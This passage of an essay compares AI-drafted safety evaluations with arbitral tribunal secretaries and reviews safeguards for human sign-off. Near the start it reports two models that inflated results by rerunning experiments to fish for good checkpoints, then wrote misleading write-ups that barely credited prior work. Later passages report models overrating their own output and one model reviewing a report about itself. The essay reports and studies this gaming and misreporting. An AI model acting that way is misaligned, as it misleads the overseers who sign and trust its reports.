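Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has published good examples of both kinds of fault. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper it had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on specialised chips. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

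Both models then wrote up their work in a way that implied success. They had rerun nearly identical experiments, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance, and reported the inflated results. Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Both models also explained their supposedly new methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye judged that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue".

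A reader who checked every sentence could therefore have approved them. The Epoch researchers had more information than most signers do. They saw the problem because they could read the models' working notes and knew how good the original method was.

Another Epoch test produced a purer case of wrong weighting. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on Epoch's own work. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment in which it gave other models too little room to answer, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra presented this as an important discovery about what those models could do, but the missing answers came from a flaw in its own setup. A reviewer who checked the 22% against the data would have found that it matched, and would have caught the mistake only by asking why so many answers were missing.

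Specialists hired to reconsider a whole case can find weak weightings in it. METR (2026), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with access to non-public material. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but METR's original review found that the report did not adequately support this. The risk could still be very low, and nothing shows that AI drafted that part of the report.

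In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the reviewers had an even greater advantage. AI agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the people who had written those papers judged the agents' work. They rejected it in both cases, although the agents had completed all the engineering without help. Few people who sign off on an AI draft will have spent months on the exact question it answers, as these reviewers had.

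AI reviewers seem to have the same uneven abilities. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI had derived from their own papers. AI models that rated the same ideas agreed only weakly with the scientists, though training a small model on the scientists' ratings narrowed the gap. AI did much better at checking whether a number matched the data. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports on AI agents that wrote studies and reviewed one another's work for twelve weeks, and finds that they were reliable checkers when they ran the code.

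All this fits the third prediction, but none of it is a proper test. A proper test would have the same people review drafts with both kinds of fault. The prediction is also only relative, because reviewers can still miss errors that are easy to check. The doctors in Biro's study missed about two thirds of the planted errors.

### Forty findings

Suppose an AI drafts a safety assessment with 40 findings, and four of them are wrong. The signer has one afternoon. She picks 10 findings at random and compares each with the test results.

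She will miss all four errors only if every one of them is among the 30 findings she did not check. The first wrong finding has a 30 in 40 chance of being there, the second then has a 29 in 39 chance, and so on:

chance of meeting no error = (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

She therefore has about a 70% chance of coming across at least one of the four errors, and about a 0.2% chance of coming across all four. Because she has checked a quarter of the findings, on average she comes across one error and the other three stay in the report. To have a 95% chance of coming across at least one, she would have to check 21 findings.

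This assumes that she recognises every error she looks at. If she recognises only a third of them, as Biro's doctors did, her chance of catching any error falls from 70% to about 30%.

If a reviewer checks 10 of a report's 40 findings and finds one error, correcting it and signing barely improves the report. One error in 10 suggests about four in all 40, which is a good reason to send the whole draft back. Checking a sample is more useful for deciding whether to trust a report than for repairing it.

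Suppose an AI drafts an evaluation with 40 findings and leaves out two others that it should have included. The signer will not discover the omissions by checking a sample of 10 findings, or even by checking all 40.

### Omissions

AI drafts leave things out. *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports that drafts in the Dartmouth study often lacked relevant follow-up questions. If a patient writes about a headache and the draft recommends a painkiller, every sentence may be correct, but the doctor still has to notice that nobody asked when the headache started.

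The study compared drafts with real replies but did not include doctors approving the drafts. It therefore shows that omissions are common, but it doesn't show that doctors approve drafts containing them. Epoch's results have the same limitation. Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns, but the researchers found out about them. The fourth prediction is plausible because signers have nothing to look up when a point is missing, but no experiment here has measured how often they overlook an omission.

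Some omissions arise from gaps in testing, before anyone starts drafting. In its September system card, Anthropic reports that outside evaluators caught recent incidents that its own tests missed, including several in which its models caused trouble during cybersecurity evaluations. It also acknowledges that its automated audit has only thin coverage of very long tasks and groups of several agents. If nobody tests a model on week-long tasks, the report will contain no false statement about how it behaves on them, so checking the draft for errors won't reveal the problem.

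Outsiders sometimes notice omissions because they bring their own questions. Anthropic had published how often Mythos 5.2 recognised a test, but cheema wanted to know how much recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, and in which direction, and argued that the company had given little or no estimate of either. Even if the published percentages were all right, they could still leave a reader unable to tell how far to trust the other results.

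Anthropic's experiment with Mythos 5 suggests that an AI review can catch some omissions. The model had the company's internal records as well as the draft, and was instructed to look for things the draft left out. It took 24 minutes to search material that would take a person days or weeks. This could make it practical to check every report by starting from the file and looking for what is missing from the draft, which is slow for a person. It could also give false comfort, because if the model rates a missing point as unimportant, its review will omit that point too.

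### One drafter, many reports

One repeated mistake occurred in tests by Gray Swan, a security company that checks whether attackers can trick Claude models into following hidden instructions. Some of the tests were supposed to run with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, but after a change in the default settings, the reasoning stayed on unless the tester explicitly disabled it. As a result, earlier system cards reported incorrect "without thinking" results for both coding and computer use.

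Gray Swan's mistake was in a setting and did not come from an AI draft, but it spread the way the fifth prediction describes. Each system card contained the same error as the one before it, so the two looked consistent, and comparing them would have reassured a reader.

Evans's study found that models without step-by-step reasoning kept producing similar ideas, which the researchers called a "hivemind". Reasoning models produced a wider range, which is evidence against the prediction. But no model of either type spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that an effect does not exist, while human scientists did so more freely. If an AI evaluator never raises the possibility that a safety measure does nothing, thousands of its reports could have the same omission.

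The researchers also found that, in 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, claims of no effect became much rarer after ChatGPT appeared. Many other things changed in science during those years, so the timing alone does not prove that AI was responsible.

Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 both inflated their results with repeated runs. Models from different companies can make the same mistake because they were trained on similar text or with similar rewards. But two models are a small sample, and they differed in that Fable 5 mentioned some of its reruns and Sol mentioned none.

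A model may also overrate its own drafts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that models preferred their own output to better human work. If an organisation has one copy of a model write an evaluation and another copy review it, the review could add very little scrutiny. The person signing may then read the draft less carefully because it has already passed a review.

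When one drafter repeats a mistake across many evaluations, the mistake can do more harm before anyone discovers it, but it is easier to repair afterwards. When a hundred secretaries each make their own mistakes, someone has to find them one award at a time. Once Gray Swan noticed the wrong setting, it could correct the affected tests, and Anthropic could publish new figures for several models together.

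### When AI improves human decisions

In some experiments, people made better decisions with AI than without it. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors five difficult cases and asked how they would treat the patients. The half who could use GPT-4 along with their usual resources scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others. They also spent longer on each case, so the benefit did not come from doing less work.

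This does not contradict the Pakistani trial, in which the researchers planted errors in half of one group's cases. Together the trials suggest that AI advice helps when it is mostly right and that doctors are poor at noticing when it is wrong. Whether a signer gains overall then depends mainly on how often the draft is wrong and how much harm each mistake does. An organisation can't determine this by measuring how careful its signers are.

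The doctors in Goh's trial asked GPT-4 questions while they worked, rather than receiving a finished answer. In another encouraging experiment, people also wrote the drafts themselves. The organisers of the 2025 ICLR conference randomly chose more than 20,000 reviews and sent the reviewers AI comments on them, for example where a criticism was too vague. Nitya Thakkar and colleagues found that 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. Researchers who did not know which versions were which considered the revised reviews more informative. These reviewers had already formed a view before they saw the AI text, and the co-arbitrators in *P v Q* said that they too had formed a view first.

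On simple tasks, a full AI draft may be good enough to use. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. On the remaining tasks, the best models met 65% of the requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if a human employee had submitted it. In the November results, none of six models reached the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

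### Where the comparison with awards fails

It matters less who judged a result when anyone can reproduce it. Many evaluations can be repeated, unlike an arbitration, which a court can't hold again to find out whether the award was right. If an AI report claims that a model resists 99% of attacks, someone else can run the attacks. In the study of 936 agents, the experiments used small language models, so reviewers could check every result by running code. The agents also kept a record linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them.

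People can check other evaluations against what happens later. A hospital, for example, can see whether the patients its doctors sent home came back the next week. After a few thousand cases, it could estimate how often AI drafts were wrong and how often doctors caught the errors, which is far more than anyone knows about drafts by tribunal secretaries.

Neither method works well for the most serious judgments about AI. If one company puts the risk of a catastrophe this year at 0.1% and another puts it at 2%, a year without a catastrophe would hardly help distinguish the better estimate. Others can rerun the tests behind such an estimate, but someone still has to weigh the results to decide between "low" and "very low", which makes the estimate much more like a tribunal's award than a measurement. Anthropic moved its estimate for alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. According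 to The Next Web, the company said the change reflected uncertainty and that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

The comparison also fails because the two cases have different moral bases. Parties to an arbitration chose a particular person and are entitled to that person's judgment, even if a secretary would have judged better. Someone who wants to know whether a drug is safe mostly wants the right answer. If an AI evaluator became more accurate than the people who sign its reports, their independent judgment could make the reports worse whenever they overruled it. Their sign-off would still identify someone who answers for the result, but that is a different reason for having it than being entitled to their judgment.

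In one respect, the signer of an AI-drafted evaluation is worse off than an arbitrator. A tribunal secretary is supposed to have no stake in the dispute, and a party could object to one who worked for the other side. Mythos 5, however, reviewed a risk report about itself. This can matter even if the model isn't trying to protect itself, because a flaw it can't detect may affect both the behaviour under review and the review.

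## Disclosure and other safeguards

Arbitrators have argued for twenty years about how to stop a secretary from taking over a decision, and most of their ideas also apply to AI drafts. These ideas include telling the parties about the help, limiting what the drafter does, and making arbitrators form a view before they read the draft. Each safeguard prevents a different failure, so a signer can follow one carefully and still approve a bad text. Few have any experimental support.

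### Telling the parties

In 2006 the New York City Bar committees recommended disclosure and informed consent as the best answer to worries about secretaries. The 2014 Young ICCA guide, which Popplewell quotes, told arbitrators to appoint a secretary only with the parties' knowledge and consent. It let the parties decide whether to discuss the secretary's tasks.

*P v Q* showed why the parties should agree on a secretary's tasks. P had accepted a secretary without setting any limits on his work. Eight months after the judgment, the LCIA changed its guidance to require the parties to agree on the tasks too. HFW's *Tribunal Secretaries* (2017) describes this as an apparent reaction to the case. The LCIA (2020) later put the requirement into its rules. A tribunal can now use a secretary only after all parties have approved the person, the tasks and any hourly rate, and it needs their agreement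 again before adding a task.

The ICC asks for less. Under its June 2026 guidance (ICC, 2026), a tribunal consults the parties before appointing a secretary and sends them the candidate's CV and a signed statement of independence. Belgium's arbitration centre, CEPANI, had no rules on secretaries until this year. According to Chambers' *The CEPANI 2026 Arbitration Rules*, CEPANI's new guidelines still allow the secretary to come from the chair's own firm.

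How much disclosure helps depends on what the parties learn. If they know only that a secretary exists, they can object to the person, perhaps over a link to the other side. Russia knew about Valasek from the start but didn't know what he was doing. If the parties receive a list of the secretary's tasks, they can refuse to let the secretary help with the merits, and a tribunal that ignores the list has broken an agreement. Neither kind of disclosure would have exposed the missing argument in the Indian railway award. The company needed to see the draft, or at least the part that described its case, to notice the omission.

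Showing the parties a full draft has serious drawbacks. It reveals who is about to win, and the losing side will want to reargue the case or look for a reason to remove an arbitrator. Even a failed attempt takes time. In *P v Q*, the LCIA took three months to decide P's challenge.

A tribunal could avoid most of this by sending each side only the summary of its own arguments and asking for corrections. The summary would not reveal the result, and the railway company would probably have noticed the missing point about records at once. This check would prevent the tribunal from leaving out an argument by accident, but not from describing it accurately and then ignoring it.

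A weakness of consent is that the parties give it before they know what they are agreeing to. The LCIA requires approval before the secretary starts work, when "legal research" might mean looking up a deadline or answering the question that later decides the case. Silence also counts as agreement if a party does not object within a reasonable time set by the tribunal. A party may stay silent because it does not want to annoy the people who will decide its case.

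The secrecy of deliberations is a strong reason not to give the parties a tribunal's emails, but an arbitral institution could still read them. When a party challenges an arbitrator, the LCIA can demand information and materials from the other arbitrators and the secretary, so it could inspect the emails P wanted without necessarily giving them to P. The losing party would have to trust the institution, but that seems better than trusting only the arbitrators it is accusing.

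The ICC has also made research on secretaries easier. For cases registered since 2021, it may publish the secretary's name unless a party objects. Researchers need these names to check whether an arbitrator's writing style changes with the secretary.

### Disclosing AI

The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) gives parties more control over an arbitrator's AI tools than the ICC gives them over a secretary. Ciarb's *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration (2025)* encourages arbitrators to consult the parties about any AI tool they want to use. Under the guideline, arbitrators should not use a tool if the parties disagree about it, and they should tell each other which tools they are using. This would help co-arbitrators decide how closely to check a colleague's draft.

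Ciarb offers a template order with a stricter procedure for "high-risk" uses, including any that could let something non-human influence the award. The tribunal must first describe the planned use to the parties, who have 14 days to comment and can ask for a hearing. After the hearing, the tribunal has another 14 days to explain how it will reduce the risks, and if it misses that deadline it can't use the tool. A disputed request could easily take a month, which is a long delay for a tool that is supposed to save time.

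The same order requires anyone who uses AI in a high-risk way to draft a document to identify the passages that the AI wrote. Readers can then see who wrote the text, but not who made the decision. If Michel Jeanniot's account of the Quebec award is accurate, he could have labelled only the legal authorities and truthfully presented the rest as his own. The parties would have known from the label which references to check first, but they would have seen it only in the finished award, when the remaining remedy was to go to court.

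Signers can also disclose only what they know, so the people who prepare a draft first have to tell the signer how they did it. Judge Neals said he did not know his intern was using ChatGPT, so a disclosure rule that applied only to judges would not have helped in his case.

### Keeping the drafter away from the merits

Popplewell's advice to keep secretaries from expressing views on the merits protects the arbitrator from anchoring, who then has no secretary's conclusion to read. The Young ICCA guide warns that restricting secretaries to administrative tasks would largely eliminate the efficiency gains.

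These positions partly overlap, since Popplewell let secretaries summarize submissions and draft the background to a decision. The disagreement is about memos that analyse the arguments and drafts of the reasons. The Spanish Arbitration Club's 2019 code, which Puertas and Álvarez cite, supports Popplewell's view and directs arbitrators not to delegate the evaluation of the parties' positions.

The ICC's current guidance also comes close to Popplewell's advice. Its examples of suitable work include legal research, draft procedural orders and the factual parts of an award, such as the chronology and the summary of each side's position. It does not mention the tribunal's reasons. However, it repeats almost word for word the sentence that the Brussels court read as allowing a secretary to draft an entire award, so a tribunal could still rely on that reading.

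Legal research is the hardest task to classify. A list of ten cases on contractual deadlines contains no opinion, but a note concluding that the deadline is valid may decide the dispute. Ciarb advises arbitrators not to delegate legal analysis or research to AI if this "could influence procedural or substantive decisions". Taken literally, this rules out delegating any useful research, because research is useful only if it can affect a decision. But Ciarb also tells arbitrators to do their own research with AI as support, so it probably meant that they should not rely on AI alone.

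Keeping the drafter away from the merits costs money. HFW gave the LCIA's recommended rates for secretaries in 2017 as £50 to £150 an hour, while an arbitrator could charge up to £450. If an analysis of the submissions takes 40 hours, a secretary would charge £2,000 to £6,000, and an arbitrator at the top rate would charge £18,000. The arbitrator might work faster, but would also have less time for the rest of the case.

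The restriction also leaves the drafter in charge of selecting the facts. If the drafter is a chatbot, it may add a recommendation that nobody requested. An organisation that wants its reviewers to choose between "low" and "very low" risk themselves should make sure the draft they receive contains the test results and no rating.

### Instructions first, scrutiny afterwards

In a 2014 article, Michael Polkinghorne and Charles Rosenberg proposed a uniform standard for secretaries. Under it, a secretary could not make decisions or draft the substantive parts of an award. A secretary could draft procedural orders and the other parts of the award if the tribunal gave detailed guidance beforehand and scrutinized the draft before finalizing it.

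Puertas and Álvarez think the Hague judgment in the Yukos case in effect extended this standard to the substantive parts, as long as the tribunal meets both conditions. The rule is sensible, but the Hague judges did not find that the Yukos tribunal had met the conditions.

The guidance is valuable because an arbitrator can't give detailed instructions without having decided something. In the turbine dispute, "draft a section on liability" leaves the decision to the secretary, but the arbitrator has already made it if she writes, "The seller is liable because the bearings failed below their rated load, and its expert did not explain why." If she sends that instruction by email, the email is also dated evidence that she reached her conclusion before the draft existed.

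But instructions can suppress useful disagreement. A secretary who finds that the expert did explain the failure may hesitate to contradict the arbitrator. An AI tool may write persuasive reasons for whatever conclusion it receives. The arbitrator would then lose the warning she might have had from trying to write the reasons herself. She could ask the drafter for a separate list of everything in the file that does not fit her instructions. This takes little time and may reveal a mistake before she becomes attached to a polished draft.

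Views differ on which arbitrators should supervise the secretary. In the 2012 Young ICCA survey, 55% of respondents said that the chair controls the secretary, and 45% said that the whole tribunal does. The Young ICCA Guide on Arbitral Secretaries favours supervision by the whole tribunal, but Popplewell held that co-arbitrators have no personal duty to supervise. The ICC requires "strict and continuous supervision" but doesn't specify how the arbitrators should share the work. It also forbids secretaries to act in ways that discourage arbitrators from talking directly to one another, which makes it harder for a secretary to become the only link between them.

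Training secretaries may leave arbitrators with fewer mistakes to find. By 2017 the ICC had a one-day course, and candidates in Hong Kong's programme had to pass a written and an oral exam. But arbitrators may also be less inclined to check a well-trained secretary's work.

### Deciding before reading the draft

The co-arbitrators in *P v Q* said they had formed a preliminary view before they saw the chairman's drafts. Researchers have tested having people form a view before they see AI advice, although not with arbitrators.

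In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos gave 199 people an AI tool that suggested how to make meals healthier and sometimes gave bad advice. Some participants had to do something before they could rely on the advice, such as making their own choice first or waiting for the AI's answer. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on bad advice more than explaining the AI's suggestions did, but participants liked the most effective designs least.

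For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify problems in X-ray images with help from an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first did not make the task take longer.

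Committing to a view first therefore seems to make people more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. That suits arbitration better than drug safety, where getting the right answer matters more than who reached it.

An X-ray also takes much less time to study than a legal file. An arbitrator has to read the file anyway, so writing down a preliminary view adds perhaps half an hour. The reviewer of an AI-drafted safety report may have thousands of test transcripts, realistically too many to assess in full. She could still look at the main results and write down her own rating, with two or three reasons, before opening the draft.

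The note has to be dated and stored where the signer can't change it later. An arbitrator could deposit it with the institution, which would open it only if a party challenged the award. R and S could then have offered stronger evidence than their word. Such notes could become a formality, with signers writing "claim probably succeeds" in every case, so an institution would also need to require reasons.

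### Checking sources and keeping drafts

In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (March 2026), a US appeals court fined two lawyers after finding at least two dozen invented citations in three related appeals. According to Mayer Brown, the court held that no court filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". Reading matters because a case can exist without supporting the point it is cited for. Confirming that a case exists takes a few minutes, so Jeanniot could have found his five false authorities in well under an hour. Checking citations is probably the quickest of these safeguards, though it doesn't catch omissions.

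The ICC allows a secretary to check citations. That works well for dates and page numbers, but a secretary who also drafted the passage may repeat a mistake when checking it. An arbitrator who delegates the checking should give it to someone who did not write the draft, and should personally read the few decisive cases.

Mayer Brown also advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI. A useful record would contain the arbitrator's early notes, the instructions or prompts, the first draft, the signed version, and the name and version of the AI model. It would show whether the decision came before the draft, but not how carefully the arbitrator read it.

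Ciarb's template agreement requires more disclosure from the parties than from the tribunal. If the arbitrators have doubts about a party's use of AI, the party must help them reproduce the output by disclosing its prompts. The arbitrators must announce their own use of AI in advance, but the agreement does not require them to keep or reveal their prompts.

Records cost almost nothing to store, but they might have to be disclosed. Mayer Brown notes that American courts have differed on whether an opponent in a lawsuit can obtain AI-generated material. If arbitrators expect the losing side to read their prompts, they may stop keeping them or do their real thinking where it isn't recorded. As with the preliminary note, the best solution may be for the institution to hold the record and keep it confidential unless there is a challenge.

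### A second person without the draft

Members of the ICC's arbitration court scrutinize every draft award before the tribunal can issue it, normally in committees of three, or alone in expedited cases. They do not decide the dispute, and they start from the tribunal's draft. This works well for finding missing reasons or inconsistent figures, but poorly for finding an argument that the draft never mentions.

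A second person who works from the file alone can't anchor on a draft they have not seen, and their notes can be compared with the draft. But this can double the work, so few organisations could do it for every decision.

They could do it for a random sample instead. Suppose an organisation's signers accept the conclusion of 95% of its AI drafts. It then gives 100 of the same files to equally qualified people who do not see the drafts, and 75% of them reach the drafts' conclusions. The gap suggests that the drafts are changing the signers' minds in about 20% of cases:

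gap = agreement after reading the draft − agreement without it = 95% − 75% = 20 percentage points

The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 files, the standard error of the 75% is about 4 points, so a gap of 20 is very unlikely to be chance. With 20 files it is almost 10 points, and the true gap could be much smaller. Someone also has to examine the cases where the two groups differ, because the gap does not show who was right. The drafts may have misled the signers, or they may have contained something that the others missed.

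### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) and its international division, the ICDR, openly use AI to draft awards in low-value construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Their "AI Arbitrator" assesses the evidence and the merits and drafts a recommended award, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). A human arbitrator reviews the draft for accuracy and issues the final decision. Mayer Brown considers the safeguards (party consent, a defined scope and mandatory human review) a useful model.

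The AI recommends the outcome, which is much further than Popplewell would have let a secretary go. But the parties know and have agreed to this, so they can hardly complain later that the human did not write the award. They could still complain if the human signed the award without reading it, because they agreed that a human would decide the case.

The reviewer should be able to catch a wrong sum, a misquoted clause or an invented case. The AAA chose a type of dispute that makes review easier, because there are no witnesses to hear and the reviewer can therefore read everything the AI read. In a small case, that may take only a few hours. A reviewer who does this before opening the draft has a reasonable chance of noticing an omitted defence. One who only checks the draft for accuracy will probably miss it, and may also accept a draft that gives too little weight to an important letter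 from the site manager.

The incentives favour the quicker method. The AAA said the tool could shorten a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, but that figure does not show how long reviewers spend on a draft or how often they change the result. Even a high rate of agreement would not show whether the draft had influenced their decisions. The AAA could test this by paying a few arbitrators to decide some cases again without the AI's draft, since it has a series of similar disputes with complete written files.

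The AAA expects to extend the tool to more complex and valuable disputes, including consumer and employment cases. Consent may mean less in those cases, because an employee may have accepted the AI years earlier in a standard contract, whereas two construction companies can choose it after a dispute begins. Worker-side lawyers already think employment arbitration favours employers, and Bloomberg Government reports that AI has added to their concerns about bias.

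Removing the human reviewer would also create legal problems. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, doubts that American courts would have to enforce an award that no human had signed off on. French law allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, although David Horton of UC Davis thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law.

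The table matches each safeguard to the failure it addresses best.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the help and the tasks | Hidden assistance | Careless review | Objections and challenges |
| Showing each side the summary of its own case | Missing arguments | Arguments that the signer ignores | Another round of comments |
| Keeping the drafter away from the merits | Anchoring on the drafter's conclusion | A slanted selection of facts | More of the signer's time |
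| Detailed instructions before drafting | A drafter who makes the decision | A wrong decision with persuasive reasons | Less disagreement from the drafter |
| Recording a view before reading the draft | Anchoring, and doubt about who decided | The signer's own mistakes | Studying the evidence first |
| Reading every cited source | Invented or misused authorities | Omissions and wrong weightings | Minutes or hours for each draft |
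| Keeping drafts and prompts | Doubt about whether the decision or the draft came first | Inattentive reading | Risks to confidentiality |
| A second person without the draft | Omissions, wrong weightings and anchoring | Mistakes that both people make | Up to twice the work |
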